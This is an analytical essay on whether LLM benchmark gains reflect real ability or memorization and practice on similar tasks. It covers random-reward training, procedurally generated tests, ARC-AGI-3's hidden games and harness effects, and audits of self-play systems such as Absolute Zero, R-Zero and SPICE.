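A random reward can raise a score because the training algorithm limits how far a token's probability can move. Under random rewards, this limit tends to push a probability back up if it falls by more than 20%, and back down if it rises by more than 20%. A token that starts at 0.5 is pushed up if it falls below 0.4 and down if it rises above 0.6. For a token that starts at 0.85, the upper limit would be 1.02, which no probability can reach, so only the upward push remains. Random rewards therefore strengthen whatever the model is already confident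 about, which on MATH-500 includes memorized answers.

There is strong evidence that Qwen2.5 memorized much of MATH-500, but it is less certain that memory explains the whole effect of random rewards. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 72.2% on plain questions but only 50.6% on questions in an unfamiliar chat format, so much of the apparent gain came from learning to handle the format. The two tests also differ in more than contamination. Shao and colleagues, who reported the effect in *Spurious Rewards* (2025), attribute it to Qwen's tendency to reason in the style of computer code, which might help more with competition problems than with long arithmetic. Training with random rewards and testing on new competition problems would better separate the two explanations.

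Later findings fit the view that contamination depends on the model. Tao and colleagues judged that GSM8K was probably in the pretraining data of a small Qwen2.5 model. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* found no leaked MATH-500 items in four models from other companies, although it used a stricter probe. Both findings support Wu and colleagues' advice to test more than one family of models.

RandomCalculation was clean when training began, but the model then practised on 700 problems from the same generator. The generator builds long expressions from stored shorter ones, so a training problem and a test problem can share one of these shorter expressions. The improvement under correct rewards shows that the model got better at this kind of expression, but it is little evidence that the model got better at mathematics in general.

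### When the generator becomes a training environment

Anyone can use a published generator to make training tasks. *REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) released more than 100 generators for this purpose, covering algebra, logic, graphs, games and other subjects. Each generator has settings for difficulty, structure and style. *TRON* (2026) lists SynLogic, Enigmata and RLVE as similar collections of text tasks, and adds 520 generators of visual tasks.

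Stojanovski and colleagues write that their library removes concerns about memorization because no two instances are identical. But random draws from a small template do repeat. If each item multiplies two three-digit numbers, a repeat is more likely than not after about 1,100 draws. More importantly, a model could still practise the template even if every instance were unique.

Nvidia used Reasoning Gym puzzles in 2025 to train Nemotron-Research-Reasoning-Qwen-1.5B, a small open model. Few developers of larger models publish a full list of their training environments. An evaluator who uses a public generator should therefore assume a recent model may have practised on that generator's templates, unless the developer's records show otherwise.

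### Withheld levels and withheld templates

Researchers who train game-playing agents met this problem earlier. OpenAI's Procgen, from 2019, is a set of 16 video games whose levels a program generates. Agents train on a limited set of levels and then play new levels of the same game. In some games, they needed as many as 10,000 training levels before they did as well on new levels as on the training levels.

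DeepMind's XLand, from 2021, varied the rules as well. Its agents trained on millions of tasks in a simulated 3D world, and the researchers tested them on games withheld from training, including hide-and-seek and capture the flag. The rules of a test game were new to the agent, though the objects and actions were familiar.

Stojanovski and colleagues did something similar with a language model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. In each category, they trained it on several kinds of task and tested it on another kind that they had withheld. The scores are in percent.

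| Category | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 5.0 | 16.7 |
| Algorithms | 52.3 | 59.7 |
| Arithmetic | 89.7 | 96.0 |
| Cognition | 40.3 | 42.3 |
| Games | 0 | 3.3 |

Each test had 50 problems, which gives the new algebra score a random error of about 5 points. The games score of 3.3% is equivalent to fewer than two problems out of 50, though Stojanovski and colleagues see it as a sign that training can create entirely new abilities.

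They also withheld whole categories. Training on algorithms alone raised the algebra score from 23.8% to 52.9% and the geometry score from 0.8% to 23.2%, although the model had not practised those templates during this training. Some of the gain may come from better formatting, because a starting score of 0.8% could mean the grading program often couldn't read the model's answers. Training on algebra or games slightly lowered the score on ARC puzzles, which ask for the rule behind a pattern of coloured cells.

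Their test on outside benchmarks is weaker evidence. After practice on generated mathematics tasks, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct gained 9.7 points on MATH, while a Llama model of similar size gained 1.1. Neither gained more than half a point on GSM8K. The only large gain came from a Qwen2.5 model on MATH, the source of MATH-500's questions, so recalled solutions may account for part of it.

### Harder settings and new combinations

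An evaluator can also keep the template and make the problems harder than any in training. When Stojanovski and colleagues switched from easy to hard settings, OpenAI's o3-mini lost 72 percentage points on code tasks, 34 on graphs and 33 on geometry. DeepSeek-R1 lost 62, 30 and 12 points on the same tasks. The researchers suggest that the models may recognize and apply solution templates instead of reasoning robustly.

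A model's accuracy can drop on longer problems even if its method still works. Suppose a model gets each step right 98% of the time and any wrong step makes the final answer wrong. It will solve about 90% of 5-step problems and 67% of 20-step problems, although its skill at each step is the same. Only a steeper fall would suggest that its method breaks down beyond the lengths it has practised.

The evaluator also has to know the hardest setting used in training, and a self-adjusting curriculum keeps raising it. In one of Stojanovski and colleagues' experiments, the model had to spell words backwards. The words started at three letters and became longer whenever the model's success rate passed 70%. A model trained this way may already have trained on settings the evaluator considers extreme.

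An evaluator can also create new templates by combining familiar rules in unfamiliar ways. The coverage calculation then applies to templates. Three different rules chosen from 20 and applied in order give 6,840 combinations, and a run of 81,920 randomly generated tasks, the size of a SPICE run, would cover practically all of them. Five rules give about 1.86 million combinations, of which the same run would cover at most 4.4%. Longer combinations are therefore more likely to be new, but they are also harder, so the evaluator needs to compare them with practised combinations of the same length.

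### ARC-AGI-3 and its hidden games

A more expensive approach is to have people design the tasks by hand and keep them secret. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded. A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and must work out the rules and the goal without instructions. Later levels combine ideas from earlier ones. The foundation published 25 games as a demonstration and kept the other 110 private. It made the private games harder than the public ones and deliberately different from them.

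The foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), attributes this design to what probably happened to ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, its earlier tests of coloured-grid puzzles. A developer can train a model on millions of similar, self-generated puzzles, which then cover the test so densely that little about it is new. As evidence, the paper cites a Gemini 3 model that used ARC's numbering of colours in its reasoning, although the prompt never mentioned it. This shows that the model had seen ARC material, but it could have learned the numbering from the public puzzles alone.

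The designers also checked that their games differed from one another. They considered two games too alike if one program could solve both and was at most half as long as the two separate solutions combined. For example, if the separate solutions took 400 and 600 lines, a shared solution of 500 lines would mean the games were too alike.

To score a level, the number of actions a person needs is divided by the number the model needs, and the result is squared, with a cap slightly above the human level. A model that needs 20 actions where a person needs 10 gets 25%. In March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5% on the 55 private games used for testing commercial models. ARC Prize lists 7.8% for GPT-5.6 and 30.2% for Claude Opus 5 in July, 99.95% for GPT-6 in September, and 100% for GPT-6.2 in November.

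These scores depend heavily on the harness, the software that passes the game to the model and determines what the model keeps between moves. The standard harness keeps only the notes the model writes, while a provider adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported the size of this effect for GPT-5.6. The table combines results from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, its score list, and Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

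| Model | Standard harness | Best listed score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The games could have leaked during testing, a risk the foundation acknowledges in its paper but describes as small. Results from the ARC Prize competition make leakage less likely as a general explanation for high scores, because competitors' systems run without internet access. Tufa Labs won with a score of 72.6%. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) reports 75.6% on the competition's public leaderboard for a system built on an open model, without training any weights on the test games.

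Practice on similar games is harder to rule out. The 25 public games show the format, and a company could have generated thousands of lookalikes between March and September. ARC Prize observed that GPT-6 Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact logical rules and invented its own shorthand for them. The model used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize also credited Opus 5's lead in July to better reasoning. A model could have developed these habits through general training or by practising on lookalikes, and the observations don't show which.

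Skill at the older ARC-AGI-2 puzzles did not reliably carry over to the ARC-AGI-3 games. Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 but 2.6% on ARC-AGI-3, and an October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 78.1% and 5.8%. Practice on ARC-style grids may explain part of this gap, but the games also require exploration and memory over many moves.

Results on the public games are much weaker evidence. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) reports nearly perfect scores on them, but warns that two of its models came out after the games did. Even with the games' names hidden, a model could recognize a game by how it looks or behaves. Such success can also be narrow. In the foundation's own tests, a harness designed from a few public games raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but left it at 0% on another.

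The best models' scores rose from below 1% to almost 100% in about six months, so even a secret, hand-designed test can quickly stop being useful for ranking them. Faisal reports that the foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027 and that the test will require models to come up with new ideas.

### Are these tasks too narrow?

Arithmetic expressions and grid puzzles are very unlike most people's jobs. Their rules are all written down, so a program can grade answers exactly, whereas an insurance clerk spends much of the day on cases that the rules don't cover. A score of 95% on three-digit products estimates performance only on that task. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* likewise leaves open whether its findings on puzzle games apply to longer, noisier and less structured work.

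For some purposes, this doesn't matter. Wu and colleagues used RandomCalculation to see whether random rewards still helped Qwen2.5 on problems it could not have memorized, so the problems didn't need to represent mathematics as a whole. Narrow tests are also good for finding weaknesses. A model that often makes mistakes in simple sums shouldn't check invoices without a calculator, although getting every sum right doesn't show that a model can check invoices well.

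Generators can also produce more realistic tasks. A program could write the accounts of an invented company, with 2,000 invoices and 37 duplicate payments. The model's task would be to find the duplicates, and the program would have the correct answer because it planted the duplicates itself. But the test would contain only the kinds of error that its programmer thought of, and real accounts contain others.

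Evaluators can check whether this matters by giving 20 models both the generated test and 100 tasks from real accounting work. If the two tests rank the models in nearly the same order, evaluators can use the generated test instead of the expensive real tasks between full evaluations. They would have to repeat the comparison for new models, since a developer who starts training on the generator could raise a model's score on the generated accounts without making it better at real ones.

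## Do the gains of self-taught models hold on new tasks?

Researchers have tested self-taught models mostly on public benchmarks, many of them older than the models, and rarely on private games or freshly generated problems. Scores on the public benchmarks rise after self-play, but it is less clear whether the models have learned to do anything new.

### The reported gains

The table shows average scores, in percent, before and after self-play.

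| System | Starting model | Benchmarks | Average score | Problems or texts supplied for self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 3 coding, 6 mathematics | 40.2 → 50.4 | One trivial program |
| R-Zero | Qwen3-4B-Base | 7 mathematics, 4 general reasoning | 35.8 → 39.5 | None |
| SPICE | Qwen3-4B-Base | The same 11 | 35.8 → 44.9 | 20,000 documents |
| R-Few | Qwen3-4B-Base | 5 mathematics, 4 general reasoning | 41.9 → 50.7 | About 11,600 questions with answers |

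The R-Zero figures come from Liu and colleagues, who re-ran it as a comparison for SPICE. R-Few, a variant of R-Zero from *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025), shows the challenger up to five existing questions at a time and also trains the solver on them. In *J-Zero*, Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026) add a third role, a judge that learns alongside the challenger and solver. They report that J-Zero beat earlier self-play methods by an average of 4.2 points on 11 benchmarks with checkable answers. It kept improving for at least ten rounds, while the earlier methods got worse after two.

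The papers on Absolute Zero, SPICE and R-Few report no search for test items among the tasks their models wrote. The omission matters most for SPICE and R-Few, because their documents and questions came from the web and could contain benchmark problems.

Comparisons between the systems are less reliable than they appear in the table. Yu and colleagues also re-ran R-Zero on Qwen3-4B-Base. Both their version and Liu and colleagues' version started from 26.3% on GPQA Diamond, but Yu and colleagues' reached 36.4%, while Liu and colleagues' reached 27.8%. R-Zero therefore gained about 10 points in one team's run and less than 2 in the other's. Liu and colleagues also reported R-Zero's best result, because its performance fell after five iterations.

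The SPICE results also contain an unexpected number of exact ties. In 19 of 44 cases (four starting models on 11 benchmarks), SPICE's score equals the best score among the other models compared. Some ties are likely on a test with 40 problems, but not on AIME scores averaged over 32 runs. The paper doesn't explain the ties. They could be errors in the table, so SPICE's lead over the other methods is uncertain.

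### What "zero data" leaves out

Zhao and colleagues list 0 training examples for Absolute Zero, 22,000 for one competing method and 484,000 for another. These counts exclude pretraining text. Alibaba has not published that text for its Qwen models, so nobody outside the company knows how many test problems it contains.

A method described as "zero data" can also depend on other models. J-Zero's judge starts as Skywork-Reward-V2, an existing model that scores answers. The challenger and solver learn from the judge's scores, so the data used to train Skywork-Reward-V2 affects both the tasks and the answers, even though nobody supplies any problems.

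### Three explanations of a gain

A higher score after self-play can have three causes:

- New ability: the model can now solve problems that were out of its reach before.
- Better use of existing knowledge: the model could already solve the problems some of the time, and now does so more often. This includes learning to give answers in a form the grading program can read.
- Practice on equivalents: the model wrote and solved semantic duplicates of the test items.

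A real gain may be a mixture of these. Each pair calls for a different observation.

| Pair | Observation that separates them |
|---|---|
| New ability or better use | Success within many attempts. If the original model eventually solves the same problems, self-play has mainly made its successes more frequent. |
| New ability or practice on equivalents | Scores on new templates. A new ability should carry over to them, while practice on equivalents should help much less. |
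| Better use or practice on equivalents | Gains on test items with and without a semantic duplicate in the task log. Better use should raise both, while practice should mainly raise the first. |

The third comparison needs a log of the tasks and a reliable search by meaning. Items with duplicates tend to be more ordinary, so the evaluator should compare items that were equally hard for the original model.

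### One attempt and many attempts

The usual measure of success within many attempts is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. If a model makes n attempts at a problem and c are correct, the estimate is:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. With 3 correct attempts out of 10, pass@1 is 30% and pass@5 is 92%.

Training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@k for large k. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving each of ten problems on any attempt, and training raises that chance to 60% on five of them and lowers it to zero on the other five. Its pass@1 rises from 10% to 30%, but its pass@50 falls from more than 99% to 50%.

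*Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (Chae, Alam and Rastogi, 2025) compared the 3- and 7-billion-parameter Absolute Zero models with the Qwen2.5-Coder models they were trained from, using HumanEval+, MBPP+ and AIME. The self-taught models did better when given few attempts per problem. With many attempts the original models did better, but the difference was not statistically significant, so the study doesn't show that self-play left the models unable to solve problems they could solve before. It also found no sign that self-play let them solve new problems, which suggests that they got better at using what they already knew rather than gaining new abilities.

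The AIME part of this evidence is weaker than the coding part. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a model that guessed at random would have a 63% chance of getting the right answer at least once in 1,000 attempts. Lucky guesses can therefore make the original model look more capable than it is. A program that passes a set of tests is much harder to produce by luck.

Chae and colleagues also argue from theory that Absolute Zero can't go beyond its original model, although this proof is weaker evidence than the experiment. They reason that training only makes the model's own outputs more or less likely, so a solution with zero probability stays at zero. But language models give almost every possible text some probability, and for very unlikely solutions the argument only limits growth to a constant factor per training step. Over Absolute Zero's 500 steps, a factor of 1.02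 per step could make a solution about 20,000 times as likely, raising its probability from one in a million to 2%. The argument also treats each question separately, whereas training a neural network on one question changes its answers to others.

### Signs of better use and signs of practice

Some of the published gains look like better use of what the model already knew. In Liu and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-4B-Base's score on GSM8K rose from 72.6% to between 89% and 93% with every method. It made little difference whether the model had practised on Python programs, questions it wrote itself or questions about documents. This is most likely because the original model already knew how to solve most of the problems but often failed to finish them or to present the answer properly. GSM8K accounts for 1.6 of R-Zero's 3.7 points of average gain.

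A clearer case is OctoThinker-3B, a small model built on Meta's Llama. Before training, it scored 3.5% on GPQA Diamond, where each question has four options and guessing would give 25%, so it must often have failed to give a readable answer. SPICE raised the score by 23 points to 26.8%, which is only about the level of guessing. The model's average over all 11 benchmarks rose by 10.5 points, and 2 of those points came from this gain.

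Other results show that what the model practises also matters. Liu and colleagues trained versions of SPICE on only one kind of document:

| Documents | Gain in mathematics | Gain in general reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics only | +13.1 points | +1.9 points |
| General only | +4.1 points | +9.1 points |

If self-play only taught the model to present its answers better, the choice of documents should matter much less. The pattern fits useful learning about a subject, but also practice on equivalents, since mathematics pages are more likely to contain versions of mathematics test problems. Searching the documents and the questions for such versions would help distinguish these explanations. Yu and colleagues found a similar pattern with R-Few, where example questions from one field usually helped most on the part of MMLU-Pro that tests the same field.

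A curriculum built without any outside material can drift away from the problems people want solved. Yu and colleagues measured the variety of R-Zero's questions by counting different two-word sequences. This measure fell from 35 to below 20 in the first 50 training steps. It later rose, but mainly because the questions had become much longer. The questions also became harder, which Yu and colleagues attribute mostly to their length. R-Zero uses majority answers as its answer key, and Liu and colleagues report that the share of these answers that were correct fell from 79% to 63%.

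R-Few's example questions kept the length and variety of its tasks steady. Such examples keep the curriculum close to human problems, but they can also bring test items into it. Searching 11,600 questions for test items before training would take little compute.

### Giving every model the same practice

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues correct for unequal practice by giving every model the same practice before comparing them. This remedy also applies to self-play, where the natural comparison is between the self-taught model and the model it started from.

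Suppose the original model scores 40% and the self-taught model scores 50%. An evaluator then trains both on the same 100,000 outside problems. If they now score 54% and 55%, ordinary training could have produced nearly all of the self-taught model's gain. If they score 54% and 62%, self-play added something that the outside problems did not.

This comparison works even when nobody can reproduce the curriculum, because it starts from the finished models. But the result is harder to interpret if a gap remains. Self-play may have taught the model a more general skill, or it may have included equivalents of particular test items that are missing from the original model's shared practice.

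To tell these apart, a developer who saved the tasks could train two fresh copies of the original model, one on all the tasks and one on all except the suspected duplicates. Neither would repeat the first run exactly, because the tasks were adjusted to the first model as it improved, and some would be too easy or too hard for a fresh copy. But both copies would have this disadvantage, so the difference between their test scores would still estimate the effect of the duplicates.

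If the tasks are gone, the developer has to run self-play again, several times with a filter against duplicates and several times without. Each run produces different tasks, so a single pair of runs could differ by chance. The average difference between filtered and unfiltered runs would describe the method in general, but it couldn't show what happened in the lost run.

Zhao and colleagues' results allow a rough comparison with ordinary training. The Absolute Zero model built on the general version of Qwen2.5-7B averages 46.8%. Alibaba's instruction-tuned version of the same model, which learned from about a million worked examples and 150,000 reinforcement learning pairs, averages 46.7%. Self-play reached the same level without those examples, which saves an impressive amount of human effort, but the result is not evidence that self-play produces abilities ordinary training could not.

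### An audit of the Absolute Zero Reasoner

The version built on Qwen2.5-Coder-7B is a good one to audit because it has the higher average score of Zhao and colleagues' two main models, and Chae and colleagues analysed the same system.

Wu and colleagues' completion test showed that Qwen2.5-7B, a close relative of the coder model's base, had memorized part of MATH-500 but almost none of Minerva Math. MATH-500 is therefore a poor test of whether models in this family can solve new problems. But self-play raised the coder model's score by similar amounts on both benchmarks, from 54.0% to 72.6% on MATH-500 and from 17.3% to 36.4% on Minerva Math. If the improvement came mainly from recalling memorized questions, the gain on Minerva Math should have been much smaller.

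The seed examples raise no concern, because the model wrote all of them except one trivial program. In a separate trial, Zhao and colleagues used problems from LeetCode, a programming practice website, as seeds. Coding scores were higher at first but levelled off at about the same point as in the standard version, and mathematics scores were lower. Benchmark-like seeds were evidently not necessary for the standard version's results.

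The reward doesn't depend on reference problems, so it can't introduce test items into training. The proposer could still reproduce test items from memory, and nobody can tell how often it did without searching the proposed tasks. Zhao and colleagues say they are releasing their code, models and logs. If the logs include the tasks, an outsider could do the search.

The paper plots benchmark scores throughout training but gives no rule for choosing the checkpoint, or saved version of the model, used for the reported scores. The random error on the overall average is about 1.2 points, so picking the best of ten checkpoints of equal ability would add at most about 2 points by luck, and less if their errors were similar. That is far too little to explain the gain of 10.2 points, but it could explain the model's whole lead of 1.8 points over the best earlier model in the comparison.

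AIME 2025 is the only mathematics test newer than the Qwen2.5 models. On this test, the coder model went from 1 to 3 correct answers out of 30, which could easily be chance. Zhao and colleagues also trained a general 7-billion-parameter model and two 14-billion-parameter models. Together, the four models went from 3 to 19 correct answers out of 120. An increase that large is unlikely to be chance, even though all four took the same 30 problems. Their 3-billion-parameter model and a Llama model did not improve on this test.

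The coding tests can serve as controls for one another. The five Qwen2.5 models that Zhao and colleagues trained gained an average of 0.3 points on HumanEval+, 1.8 on MBPP+ and 9.0 on LiveCodeBench. The first two are well-known sets of short exercises on which the models already scored between 65% and 81%, so they had less room to improve. Still, a curriculum full of remembered benchmark problems should have helped on these two in particular. LiveCodeBench is harder, and its problems date from May 2023 to February 2025. Scoring the last five months separately would show whether the gain holds on problems published after Qwen2.5, but Zhao and colleagues report only the combined score.

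The Llama model is another kind of control, because Wu and colleagues found much less memorized test material in Llama 3.1. Its average score rose by only 3.2 points. Zhao and colleagues attribute the small gain to the model's lower starting ability, but it may also be because the model had memorized less of the tests. Results from one model aren't enough to separate these explanations.

The strongest claim the evidence supports is that practice on self-written Python tasks made Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters more likely to solve mathematics problems at the first attempt, including problems published after the original models. The evidence doesn't establish that any of the self-taught models gained an ability its original lacked, and Chae and colleagues' results suggest otherwise.
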